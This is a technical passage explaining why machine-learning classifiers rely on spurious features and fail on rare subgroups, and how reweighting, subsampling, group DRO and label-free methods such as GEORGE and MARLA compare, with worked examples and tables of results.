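Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, built a linear model in which memorisation has a definite cost. Each example has three kinds of feature:

x_core = y + normal noise with variance s²_core

x_spu = z + normal noise with variance s²_spu

x_noise = N further features, each normal with mean 0 and variance ν²/N.

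Here y is the label, and z equals y in the dominant subgroup and −y in the rare one. The noise features contain no information about y or z. When N is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about ν².

Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w therefore changes that example's score and almost nothing else. Memorising an example by raising its score by m means adding m/ν² times its noise vector, which adds m²/ν² to the squared length of w. This added length matters because the max-margin classifier, which ERM approaches as regularisation vanishes, points along the shortest w that gives every training example a score of at least 1.

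Suppose the ordinary features leave an example short of a score of 1. Memorisation has to make up the shortfall. If w now stands for the weights on the ordinary features only, the shortest solution minimises

‖w‖² + (1/ν²) × (sum of squared shortfalls).

Multiplying by ν²/n turns this into

average squared shortfall + (ν²/n) · ‖w‖².

This is regularised ERM again, with a different loss and a penalty of ν²/n. Weak regularisation had removed the influence of the subgroups' sizes by making every training example a hard constraint. Memorisation restores that influence, because the classifier can now relax each constraint separately, and each relaxation increases the objective.

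The effect shows up in the 2020 example of Sohoni and colleagues if every example sits at its subgroup's centre and also has its own noise vector. With a very large number of dominant examples, memorising them all is too expensive, so w must give them a score of 1 through the two ordinary features. The rare centre then reaches the boundary when the number of rare training examples is

ν² · |a·b|/(‖a‖²‖b‖² − (a·b)²) = ν²/72.

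The table uses ν² = 720 and 100,000 dominant examples. The scores are for new examples, with w rescaled to length 1 over the ordinary features.

| Rare training examples | Dominant score | Rare score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 | −1.24 |
| 10 | 5.37 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.64 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

The classifier gets every rare training example right in all four rows. In the first row, it does so by memorising the example, and it misclassifies new rare examples. Without noise vectors, a single rare example would have been enough to give both subgroups a score of 2.91.

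When ν² is small compared with n, the threshold here is a number of rare examples rather than a share, so adding dominant examples does not change it. When ν²/n is large, the implied penalty is strong and the threshold becomes a share again. That share rises towards 2/7, the threshold for extremely strong regularisation, even though the loss has no explicit penalty.

### Why the spurious feature can be cheaper

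Sagawa and colleagues also made the core feature noisy, so a classifier that relies on it alone gets some examples of every subgroup wrong and has to memorise them. The researchers compared two extreme strategies for fitting all the training data.

The first uses the spurious feature and ignores the core one. If the spurious feature has no noise, a weight of 1 gives every dominant example a score of 1 at no further cost. Rare examples get −1, so each has a shortfall of 2. The squared length is

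1 + 4 × (number of rare examples)/ν².

The second strategy uses only the core feature. With s²_core = 1, the average squared shortfall is at least about 0.46 whatever weight that feature gets, so the squared length is at least 0.46 × n/ν². The squared length grows with the number of rare examples under the first strategy and with the total number of examples under the second. When n is large compared with ν², using the spurious feature gives the smaller squared length if the rare fraction is below about 12%.

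Sagawa and colleagues prove the general versions of both bounds, with unspecified constants. Their main theorem then covers classifiers that mix the two features. It concerns the max-margin classifier and assumes

- a dominant share of at least 1 − 1/2001,
- s²_core ≥ 1,
- s²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100 × number of dominant examples)),
- ν² ≤ (number of dominant examples)/600²,
- at least 100 rare training examples.

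For every large enough N, the worst-subgroup error is then at least 2/3 with high probability over the training data. By contrast, a model without noise features (N = 0) has a worst-subgroup error below 1/4 when s²_core = 1, s²_spu = 0, the data are unlimited, and training reweights the loss so that each subgroup counts equally.

These conditions are demanding. If the training set has at least 100 rare examples and they make up at most one in 2,001 of the total, it must contain at least 200,100 examples. At that size, the spurious feature's standard deviation can be no more than about 0.06. The theorem shows that memorisation can ruin a classifier that would otherwise have worked, but its constants are much too loose to predict where this starts.

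The comparison also changes two things at once if one reads it as a statement about ERM. Plain ERM fails in this setting without any noise features. For s²_core = 1 and a noiseless spurious feature, the true log-odds of the label +1 are

2x_core + z · log((1 − α)/α),

and unregularised logistic regression learns exactly these weights from unlimited data. At α = 1/2001 the second coefficient is 7.6, and the error on the rare subgroup is 99.7%. Reweighting sets that coefficient to zero, which brings the error down to 16%. So in the theorem the noise features undo the benefit of reweighting. They do not spoil an ERM classifier that was working.

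### The simulation

For their simulation, Sagawa and colleagues used 3,000 training points, 90% of them dominant. Each point had 100 core features with variance 100 and 100 spurious features with variance 1. They passed these through a layer of fixed random weights, which can produce any number of new features, and trained unregularised logistic regression on those features with the reweighted loss. The lowest worst-subgroup error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. As the number of random features grew, worst-subgroup error levelled off at around 55%, while average error fell.

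The calculation above predicts nearly the same plateau. Averaging 100 core features with variance 100 gives one feature with variance 1, and the spurious features average to one with variance 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues found that the small linear model with these variances behaved like the random-feature model once both were heavily overparameterised. Minimising the average squared shortfall numerically at α = 10%, with a negligible penalty, gives weights of about 0.56 on the core feature and 0.67 on the spurious one. These weights give an error of about 58% on new rare examples and 1.5% on dominant ones.

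Three variations support the explanation. Larger models did better on the worst subgroup when the spurious features had a mean of zero, and so contained no information about z, and also when there were equal numbers of dominant and rare examples. When the spurious features were noisier than the core ones, larger models no longer did worse on that subgroup, since relying on the spurious features would then require more memorisation.

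Trained networks also show evidence of memorisation, though it is less direct. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses no subgroup labels to pick out training images that a converged network seems to have fitted individually. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data on this basis raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true subgroups were known. This gain would be hard to achieve unless the memorised images came largely from rare subgroups.

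### Geometric skew

When the core feature is noisy, ERM also uses the spurious feature because the two together predict the label better than either alone. Nagarajan and colleagues found that ERM still relies on the spurious feature when the core features determine the label perfectly, provided that fitting many examples takes a longer weight vector than fitting few.

They first measured this on handwritten digits, represented by enough random features to make the two classes linearly separable. The length of the max-margin w grew as they added training images. They do not explain this observation, but suspect that a larger sample contains more of the unusual images that are hard to fit.

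Suppose the data also has a spurious feature that is +1 or −1. Let w_all be the shortest vector of core weights that gives every example a score of at least 1, and let w_rare be the shortest that does so for the rare examples alone. Because there are few rare examples, w_rare is shorter than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length geometric skew and distinguish it from statistical skew.

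A classifier that ignores the spurious feature has length ‖w_all‖. One that gives it a weight v between 0 and 1 already has a score of v on each dominant example, so the core features need to supply only 1 − v. The rare examples start at −v and need 1 + v, but there are few of them. If ‖w_rare‖ is small enough, paying extra for these costs less than the saving on the rest, and the max-margin classifier accepts the trade. Writing r for ‖w_rare‖/‖w_all‖, the theorem states that

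1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

| r | Lower bound on v | Upper bound on v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 99 |

The lower bound guarantees reliance on the spurious feature only when r is below 1/4. Suppose the squared length grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it does when each one needs memorising. Then r is about √α, and the guarantee applies only when the rare fraction is below about 1/16, or 6.25%. The upper bound rules out any positive weight at r = 1. The four-point example in the earlier section on regularisation has this value of r. There, the core feature equals the label, and fitting one example fits them all.

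If v, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, is large enough, the model can misclassify new rare examples. When a dominant training example has a score of exactly 1 and v = 0.8, the core features contribute only 0.2. An otherwise identical example with the spurious feature reversed therefore scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the digit experiment, as the spurious feature became more correlated with the label in training, accuracy fell steadily on images where that feature was reversed.

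Longer training fixes the delay caused by duplicated examples but not this failure, because the theorem is about the max-margin classifier itself.

### Does a larger model hurt the rare subgroup?

Sagawa and colleagues also increased the size of models trained on photographs. The table gives their worst-subgroup errors. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the rare subgroup was blond men.

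| Data | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, overparameterised | Plain ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% at the largest sizes | over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% at every size |

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained image and language models of many widths and depths on four tasks with spurious features, and found that larger models never did worse on the worst subgroup. On Waterbirds, an image network with 152 layers had a worst-subgroup error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers when both were first trained on other images. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

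The two sets of results agree where they overlap. Pham and colleagues used plain ERM throughout, and in the last column of the table model size makes little difference either. When they repeated the earlier set-up with plain ERM, the worst-subgroup error on Waterbirds settled at around 50%. A small ERM model already does badly on the rare subgroup, so memorisation can add little error. The same is true of the linear model. With α = 10%, a noiseless spurious feature and no noise features, plain ERM has an error of 54% on the rare subgroup, close to the 58% in the heavily overparameterised calculation.

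The gains from pretraining have a different source. A deeper pretrained network has different features as well as more parameters, and if those features describe birds more clearly, the boundary can depend less on the background. Adding random features to a fixed representation does not have this benefit. Pham and colleagues do not separate the effect of different features from that of more parameters, though the flat results for networks trained from scratch suggest that the gains did not come from parameters alone.

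A larger model can still hurt plain ERM if the small model would have done well. In the 2020 example with no regularisation and no noise in the ordinary features, the two-dimensional classifier gets both subgroups right, but a larger model can lose this accuracy by memorising training examples.

Theory also seemed to support larger models. Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) studied regression on random features in *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* and concluded that overparameterisation either reduces the rare subgroup's error or does not increase it. In the abstract of the 2022 preprint of the same title, Maity, Roy and colleagues had claimed that it always reduces this error.

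In their model, both subgroups have the same distribution of features, spread evenly over a sphere. What differs is the rule for the outcome: β₀·x plus noise in the rare subgroup and β₁·x plus noise in the dominant one. With δ = β₁ − β₀ and label noise of variance t², the preprint derives the limit

rare error → ‖β₀‖² · B + ‖δ‖² · M₁ + (β₀·δ) · M₂ + t² · V,

as the numbers of features, examples and random features grow in fixed proportion. B is the bias that would remain with a single group, V is the effect of label noise, and M₁ and M₂ come from fitting one model to two rules. All four have explicit formulas. The preprint reads the trend with model size off plots of these formulas, because the expressions are too complicated to interpret directly.

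This result differs from that of Sagawa and colleagues in three assumptions. The first is that identical features can have different correct outcomes in the two subgroups. No model can then be right on both, so much of the rare subgroup's error comes from the difficulty of the task itself. The task also has no core feature that a small model would learn but a large one would fail to use.

The measure of error also matters. Suppose the two subgroups follow opposite rules, so that β₁ = −β₀, and 80% of the examples are dominant. The best single linear rule is then 0.8β₁ + 0.2β₀ = −0.6β₀, and the rare subgroup's squared error is 1.6² = 2.56 times ‖β₀‖². Shrinking every prediction to zero reduces this error to ‖β₀‖², but it doesn't improve classification because it doesn't make any of the signs correct.

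Maity and colleagues found that the result does not carry over to a classification version, where larger models helped the rare subgroup when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of controlling the signal-to-noise ratio in classification. A simpler explanation is geometric. If features are equally likely to point in any direction, two linear rules at an angle of θ degrees agree on a share 1 − θ/180 of the examples. As a model learns the dominant rule more accurately, its accuracy on the rare subgroup moves towards that share, which is 67% at 60° and 33% at 120°. The effect changes from improvement to harm at 90°, as it does with the sign of a·b.

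The last difference is the choice of random features. The preprint first analysed ordinary linear regression, where the rare subgroup's error can grow with model size. If the two subgroups share the same rule and there are γ > 1 times as many features as examples, the error tends to

‖β₀‖²(1 − 1/γ) + t²/(γ − 1).

For ‖β₀‖² = 1 and t² = 0.1, it rises from 0.60 at γ = 2 to 0.91 at γ = 10. The first term appears because n examples determine the coefficients in only n directions, and the shortest solution sets the rest to zero. Maity and colleagues moved to random features because this rise did not match the experiments of Pham and colleagues. That is a reasonable way to choose a model of neural networks, but it makes the agreement with those experiments weak evidence for the theory.

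### Exact results for a ridge penalty

More recent work gives exact formulas for how much a regularised model relies on spurious features when the numbers of features and examples are comparable. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) considered d core features, d spurious features and an outcome that depends linearly on the core features alone. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty λ.

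To measure reliance, they replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example and keep its spurious ones. C is the covariance between the model's output on this hybrid and the original outcome. It is zero if the model ignores the spurious features. For normally distributed features with covariance Σ, C is close with high probability to

C(λ) = θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ holds the true weights, scaled to length 1, and P keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the others to zero. The number τ solves

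1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ].

With many features and few examples, the fit behaves as though the penalty were stronger, with an effective value greater than λ.

A simple case makes the formula easier to read. Let all features have variance 1, and let each core feature have a correlation of ρ with one spurious partner and none with the others. Then

C = ρ²τ/((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

This is zero at τ = 0, rises to (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2 at τ = √(1 − ρ²), and then falls as a strong penalty shrinks all the weights. The next table uses ρ = 0.8, ten examples per core feature and label noise of variance 1. The test loss comes from a related formula in the same paper.

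| Penalty λ | Reliance C | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.008 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| 0.084 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| 5.8 | 0.08 | 1.64 |

A developer who picks λ for the lowest test loss will choose a value near 0.22, where reliance is close to its peak. Bombari and Mondelli prove more generally that if the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples per feature, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and increasing. When label noise makes the core weights uncertain, the spurious features help to predict the outcome, as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

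So far this matches the lesson from two dimensions, that removing the penalty removes the reliance. It stops being true for overparameterised models. Bombari and Mondelli analysed ridge regression on p random features, with p growing faster than n, and proved that its predictions match those of ordinary linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ_eff = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) · λ/μ₁².

Here μ₁² measures the linear part of the function that produces the random features, and μ̃² measures the nonlinear part. The first term stays positive even when λ is zero. It has the same form as the penalty ν²/n from memorisation, and for the same reason. The nonlinear part of the random features gives each training example a direction that is almost unique to it, which the model can use to fit that example alone.

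Experiments with d = 400 and n = 2,000 tested the prediction. For the common function tanh, the effective penalty at λ = 0 is about 0.05, and C was clearly positive. For a function chosen to be almost linear, the effective penalty is about 0.005, and C was close to zero. A two-layer neural network trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also still relied on the spurious features when trained with almost no penalty. These results concern squared error and a covariance, so a positive C does not show that any subgroup is misclassified.

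Researchers have derived rates but no comparable formula for networks that learn their own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a spurious feature that is easier to learn slows the learning of the feature that determines the label. In their experiments, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the other feature, and separate groups of hidden units represented the two.

Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, asked how far the rare examples move the solution at all. Let S₁ and S₀ be the covariance matrices of the dominant and rare examples, n₁ and n₀ their numbers, and θ₁ and θ₀ the least-squares solutions for each subgroup alone. The solution θ for all the data then satisfies

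‖θ − θ₁‖ ≤ 2 · [largest eigenvalue of n₀S₀]/[smallest eigenvalue of n₁S₁] · (1 + ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖).

If 1% of examples are rare and all variances equal 1, the factor in front of the last bracket is about 0.02, so the dominant subgroup almost entirely determines the solution. But the theorem requires both covariance matrices to be invertible. Without a small ridge penalty, that takes at least as many rare examples as features. With many features, the smallest eigenvalue of the dominant subgroup's covariance matrix also tends to be close to zero, and the bound then allows almost any distance.

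Bachoc and colleagues measured the same distance for an 18-layer image network on a two-class task with about 3% rare examples. They trained it on the dominant subgroup alone and then continued on all the data. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their length, yet this took 469 passes over the training set on average. They measured subgroup accuracy on the training images, so the experiment cannot show whether the network learned something that holds for new rare images or memorised the old ones.

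## Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO in the same example

The rare fraction α enters ERM's objective only as a weight on the rare subgroup's loss. A developer who knows which training examples are rare can change that weight without collecting any new data. Multiplying the loss on each rare example by k gives

(1 − α) · ℓ(w·a) + kα · ℓ(w·b).

Apart from a constant factor, the weighted objective is ERM's objective for data with a larger rare fraction. Weighting the rare group by k multiplies the odds α/(1 − α) by k, so the earlier results on how the boundary depends on α still apply.

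### How much weight is enough

In the 2020 example at R = 1, the critical fraction of 0.37% corresponds to odds of about 0.0037. At α = 0.1% the odds are about 0.0010, so a weight of about 3.7 puts the rare centre on the boundary. The table shows the effect of larger weights, ignoring the noise.

| Weight k on rare examples | Angle of the normal | Dominant score | Rare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 53° | 5.60 | −0.78 |
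| 3.7 | 63.4° | 5.37 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 70° | 5.13 | 0.51 |
| 33 | 80° | 4.63 | 1.28 |
| 151 | 90° | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 999 (equal weighting) | 102° | 3.09 | 2.78 |
| 1,427 (same line as group DRO) | 104° | 2.91 | 2.91 |

With noise of s = 0.25, a weight of only 8.5 on each rare example gives 98% accuracy on the rare subgroup, although the rare examples still carry less than 1% of the total weight. The usual choice is k = (1 − α)/α, here 999, which gives the two subgroups equal total weight.

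As k grows, the normal turns towards b, and above a weight of about 141,000 the classifier misclassifies the dominant centres instead of the rare ones. With any weight between 3.7 and 141,000, it classifies all four centres correctly, so when the noise is small the developer does not need to know the ideal value.

Equal weighting leaves the dominant subgroup with a slightly higher score than the rare one. The vector a is longer than b, so near this angle a small turn of the normal changes the dominant score more than the rare score. The dominant subgroup therefore influences the boundary more, even with equal weights.

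### How group DRO sets the weights

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any subgroup. It averages within each subgroup separately, so α drops out of the objective. The difficulty is that the subgroup with the highest loss can change from one training step to the next. The standard algorithm avoids abrupt changes by using the fact that the highest of several losses equals the largest weighted average of them:

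max over subgroups of L_g = max over q of Σ q_g · L_g,

where L_g is the average loss of subgroup g and the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. Each training step multiplies every q_g by exp(η · L_g), for a small step size η, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. It then moves w a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. A subgroup with a high loss gains weight until its loss has come down.

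Sohoni and colleagues note that this procedure is guaranteed to converge when the loss is convex and bounded and does not change too steeply. After T steps, the average of the weight vectors so far has a worst-subgroup loss that exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount of order 1/√T. Logistic regression with a norm bound meets these conditions if the features are bounded, but neural networks do not, because their losses are non-convex.

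In the 2020 example, group DRO puts weights of 7/17 (41%) on the dominant subgroup and 10/17 (59%) on the rare one. At α = 0.1%, this is the same as giving each rare example 1,427 times the weight of each dominant example. Group DRO gives the same result as reweighting, but it finds the weight during training. It also gives the 104° line at every R, whereas the normal under equal weighting moves from 90° when R is very small to 104° when R is very large.

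### The price for the dominant subgroup

With little noise, turning the boundary barely reduces accuracy, because both subgroups end up many standard deviations away from it. With more noise, there is a trade-off. The next table uses s = 2, and its first row is ERM's limit as α goes to 0.

| Angle of the normal | Dominant accuracy | Rare accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45° (ERM) | 99.8% | 24.0% |
| 63.4° | 99.6% | 50.0% |
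| 90° | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 104° (group DRO) | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Turning the normal from 45° to 90° raises rare accuracy by 60 points and lowers dominant accuracy by about two. Turning it the last 14° raises rare accuracy by less than nine points and lowers dominant accuracy by five. If one example in a thousand is rare, switching from ERM to group DRO corrects about seven rare examples in every 10,000 and misclassifies about 700 more dominant ones. This might be worthwhile if the rare examples are untreated collapsed lungs, but a weight that turns the normal only to 90° would give most of the improvement in rare accuracy with less than a third of the additional dominant errors.

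Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that if a model's subgroup losses are not all the same as ERM's, its loss must be higher than ERM's on at least one subgroup. Otherwise, its loss would be equal or lower on every subgroup and lower on at least one, so its average loss would be below ERM's. That is impossible because ERM minimises average loss.

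The lemma does not hold for accuracy. In the 2020 example with very little noise, group DRO classifies the rare subgroup correctly and barely lowers accuracy on the dominant subgroup, although the dominant subgroup's loss rises. The lemma also applies only to losses on the distribution on which ERM minimised average loss, so with limited training data another model can still do better than ERM on every subgroup of a test set.

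### Why weights stop mattering on separable data

Reweighting has less effect when regularisation is weak. For large R, balancing the pulls of the two subgroups in the 2020 example gives approximately

dominant score − rare score ≈ (1/R) · [log((1 − α)/(kα)) + 0.36].

The weight k changes this gap by only (log k)/R, so a weight of 999 narrows it by about 0.7 at R = 10 and 0.07 at R = 100. The table shows how the rare scores converge at α = 0.1%.

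| Norm bound R | Rare score with ERM | Rare score with equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.78 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 2.90 |

This is harmless in two dimensions, but not in an overparameterised model that memorises the rare examples. Sagawa and colleagues point out that reweighting cannot prevent memorisation, because the weighted and unweighted solutions approach the same max-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero.

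Group DRO has a similar weakness. Once a model fits every training example with near-zero loss, its highest subgroup loss is also near zero, so the objective is nearly the same for a model that memorised the rare examples and one that learned the right feature. With stronger regularisation, the weights affect the learned model again. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced the worst-subgroup error of overparameterised models trained with reweighting, although their average error rose.

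### Why discarding data can still help

Subsampling randomly removes examples from the larger subgroups until all subgroups are the same size. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, this has the same effect as equal weighting for any loss. On separable training data the two methods can differ greatly, because removing an example removes its constraint on the max-margin classifier, while giving it a smaller weight leaves the constraint in place.

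The memorisation version of the 2020 example shows the difference. The middle column repeats the earlier scores for ν² = 720 and 100,000 dominant examples, and the last column gives the scores when the dominant examples are cut to match the number of rare ones.

| Rare training examples | Rare score, all data | Rare score after subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.24 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 2.76 |
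| 1,000 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

After subsampling, memorising the dominant examples is about as difficult as memorising the rare ones, so the boundary no longer has to favour the dominant subgroup. However, the calculation overstates how well subsampling works with very small samples, because real examples scatter around their centres and a boundary based on one or two of them would be unreliable.

Sagawa and colleagues found a large benefit from subsampling on CelebA, although it left only 3.4% of the training data. An overparameterised network trained on the subsampled data had a worst-subgroup error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Making the network larger reduced worst-subgroup error with subsampling but increased it with reweighting.

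Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a different explanation that does not require memorisation. The max-margin classifier depends only on the outermost examples of each label, and a larger sample from a normal distribution reaches further out. The highest of 100,000 draws is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 100 is about 2.5. The dominant cloud therefore extends further than the rare one and pushes the boundary away.

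They prove that the classifier's direction approaches a/‖a‖, as if there were no rare examples, when the difference in reach is more than about twice the length of p, the part on which the two label-signed means differ. Subsampling makes the two clouds extend equally far, and the resulting classifier has a lower worst-subgroup error. If the features are uniformly distributed, discarding data brings no such benefit, because a uniform distribution has no tails and so large and small samples already reach almost equally far.

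This effect is modest in the 2020 example. With s = 0.5, 100,000 dominant examples and 100 rare ones, it lowers the rare score of the max-margin classifier from 2.91 to about 2.5. With few features and many rare examples, the effect cannot put the rare centre on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier gives every rare training example a positive score, so their average score is positive, and the true centre's score is close to that average. Tails can explain why a classifier makes more errors on the rare subgroup, but not why it gets most of that subgroup wrong.

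Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their account by reducing the features of a trained image network to four. When they trained only a linear layer on these features, subsampling raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear layer with four features has little capacity to memorise thousands of images. But the network that produced the features had already been trained on the full, unbalanced data, so memorisation may have shaped the features themselves.

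Discarding data also makes the result depend on which examples remain. In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, worst-subgroup accuracy varied more between runs with subsampling than with reweighting on almost every dataset.

Heavy weights on a few examples carry a similar risk. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, worked out the best weight for linear regression with two subgroups that differ only in their intercepts. If the rare subgroup makes up a share α of the training data and half of the test data, the share of the total weight it should have is approximately

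(1/2 + hα)/(1 + h), with h = t²(d + 1)/(n · D² · α(1 − α)).

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of features, t² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, and D is the difference between the intercepts. With unlimited data, h is zero and the best share is one half. For α = 5%, ten features, and t and D both equal to 1, the best share is 49% with 10,000 examples and 42% with 1,000. The formula gives the share that minimises average loss on a balanced test set, so it does not directly give the best weight for the worst subgroup.

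### Training without subgroup labels

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all require knowing which subgroup each training example belongs to. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, estimates the subgroups instead. It first trains a network with ERM, reduces the features from the layer before the output to a few dimensions, and uses them to cluster the examples of each label separately. It then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as subgroups.

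Clustering should be easy in the 2020 example because the two clouds with the same label are 8.2 units apart, more than eight standard deviations at s = 1. But Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore also splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and keeps the extra ones that are distinct enough.

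GEORGE raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true subgroup labels reached 89.3%. Poor clusters probably explain most of this gap. Blond men made up 6% of the blond training examples but only 14% of the cluster that matched them best, so raising that cluster's weight mostly raised the weight of blond women. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a network pretrained on other images, the best cluster was 93% blond men and worst-subgroup accuracy rose to 87.3%. The pretrained features gave worse results on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two kinds of features.

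Other methods use the mistakes of a first model to find rare examples. Garg and colleagues calculate how well this works when the first model predicts the spurious attribute instead of the label, apart from a small error rate ε. The rare subgroup's share of all mistakes is then

(1 − ε)α/((1 − ε)α + ε(1 − α)).

For α = 5% and ε = 2%, rare examples make up 72% of the mistakes. Mistakes are most useful for identifying rare examples when ERM misclassifies much of the rare subgroup and almost none of the dominant one. In the 2020 example with little noise and α = 0.1%, every mistake is a rare example. At s = 2, only about a quarter of the mistakes are rare examples, because even a 0.2% error rate on the dominant subgroup produces more mistakes than there are rare examples.

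A model that fits its training data perfectly misclassifies none of it, so these methods need held-out data or a deliberately limited first model. Stromberg and colleagues use a limited first model in their method, RAD-UW. They train a linear layer with a strong penalty on the absolute values of its weights, mark the examples it misclassifies as rare, and train a second layer that gives those examples more weight. Strong regularisation harms the rare subgroup in a final model, but it is useful in the first layer, which only has to find rare examples. On CelebA, replacing the first layer's penalty with an L2 penalty lowered worst-subgroup accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4%.

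Many methods that train without subgroup labels still use them on a validation set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The next table shows how much this can matter. *Just Train Twice*, an influential method from 2021, trains a first model briefly and then retrains with extra weight on its mistakes. MARLA, the method of Gourabathina and colleagues, gives more weight to held-out examples for which an ERM model assigned the true label a low probability. It then finds the few feature directions in which those examples vary most and corrects the model's outputs only along those directions. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles is a method from 2025. All figures come from the comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues, who ran some of the methods and took other figures from the original papers.

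| Method | Subgroup labels in validation | Worst-subgroup accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-subgroup accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | no | 91.0% | 81.9% |
| MARLA | no | 90.1% | 82.8% |

Without validation labels, Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage on Waterbirds and did worse than ERM on CelebA. The two newer methods did well without them. Restricting the correction to a few directions seems important for MARLA, since retraining the whole last layer with the same example weights gave 82.0% on Waterbirds.

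MARLA also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 84.1% to 93.7%. Rare examples make up a much larger share of the Waterbirds test set than of the training set, so this gain doesn't contradict the lemma about ERM. When Sohoni and colleagues weighted their test results to match the training shares, GEORGE lowered overall accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7%.

Garg and colleagues (2026) keep the estimated subgroups in the finished model. Their neural classification tree sends correctly classified training examples to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one, and can repeat the split several times. The hard branches received 82% of the land birds on water and 73% of the blond men. Each prediction from the tree therefore also indicates whether the image was classed as easy or hard.

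### Wrong and missing subgroup labels

A few errors in the subgroup labels can undo much of the balancing when the rare subgroup is small. Suppose α = 1% and 5% of the subgroup labels are wrong. Of every 10,000 examples, 95 are rare and correctly labelled, while 495 are dominant but labelled rare, so only 16% of the examples labelled rare are truly rare. After reweighting or subsampling to equalise the labelled subgroups, the truly rare examples have about 8% of the total weight instead of 50%. In the 2020 example at R = 1, this lowers the rare score from 2.78 to 1.75, which leaves the rare centre on the correct side but much closer to the boundary.

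Stromberg and colleagues prove that, as the error rate in the subgroup labels approaches one half, the worst-subgroup accuracy of reweighting and subsampling falls to that of ERM. Their theorem assumes squared loss, equal covariances, and core and spurious directions that do not interact. In their experiments on CelebA, RAD-UW did better than the methods that used subgroup labels once 10% of those labels were wrong. On Waterbirds, the errors made little difference because the retraining data was already balanced. RAD-UW still needed a small set of correct subgroup labels to choose its settings.

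Leaving a subgroup out of group DRO can be worse than using ERM. In the 2020 example with α = 1% and R = 1, ERM gives the rare subgroup a score of about 0.6. If the developer does not know about that subgroup and group DRO trains only on the dominant subgroup's loss, the normal returns to 45° and the rare subgroup's score falls to −1.41.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove that every problem with two or more subgroups has at least one subgroup whose omission from the group DRO objective either leaves ERM's solution among the optimal ones or allows a solution with a higher loss on that subgroup than ERM's. They also simulated one known subgroup and one omitted subgroup a fifth of its size. Accuracy on the omitted subgroup was 84.9% with ERM and 49.1% with group DRO. They designed the spurious features to have opposite relations to the label in the two subgroups, so the experiment shows how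 serious the harm can be but not how often it occurs.

### When the remedies do worse than ERM

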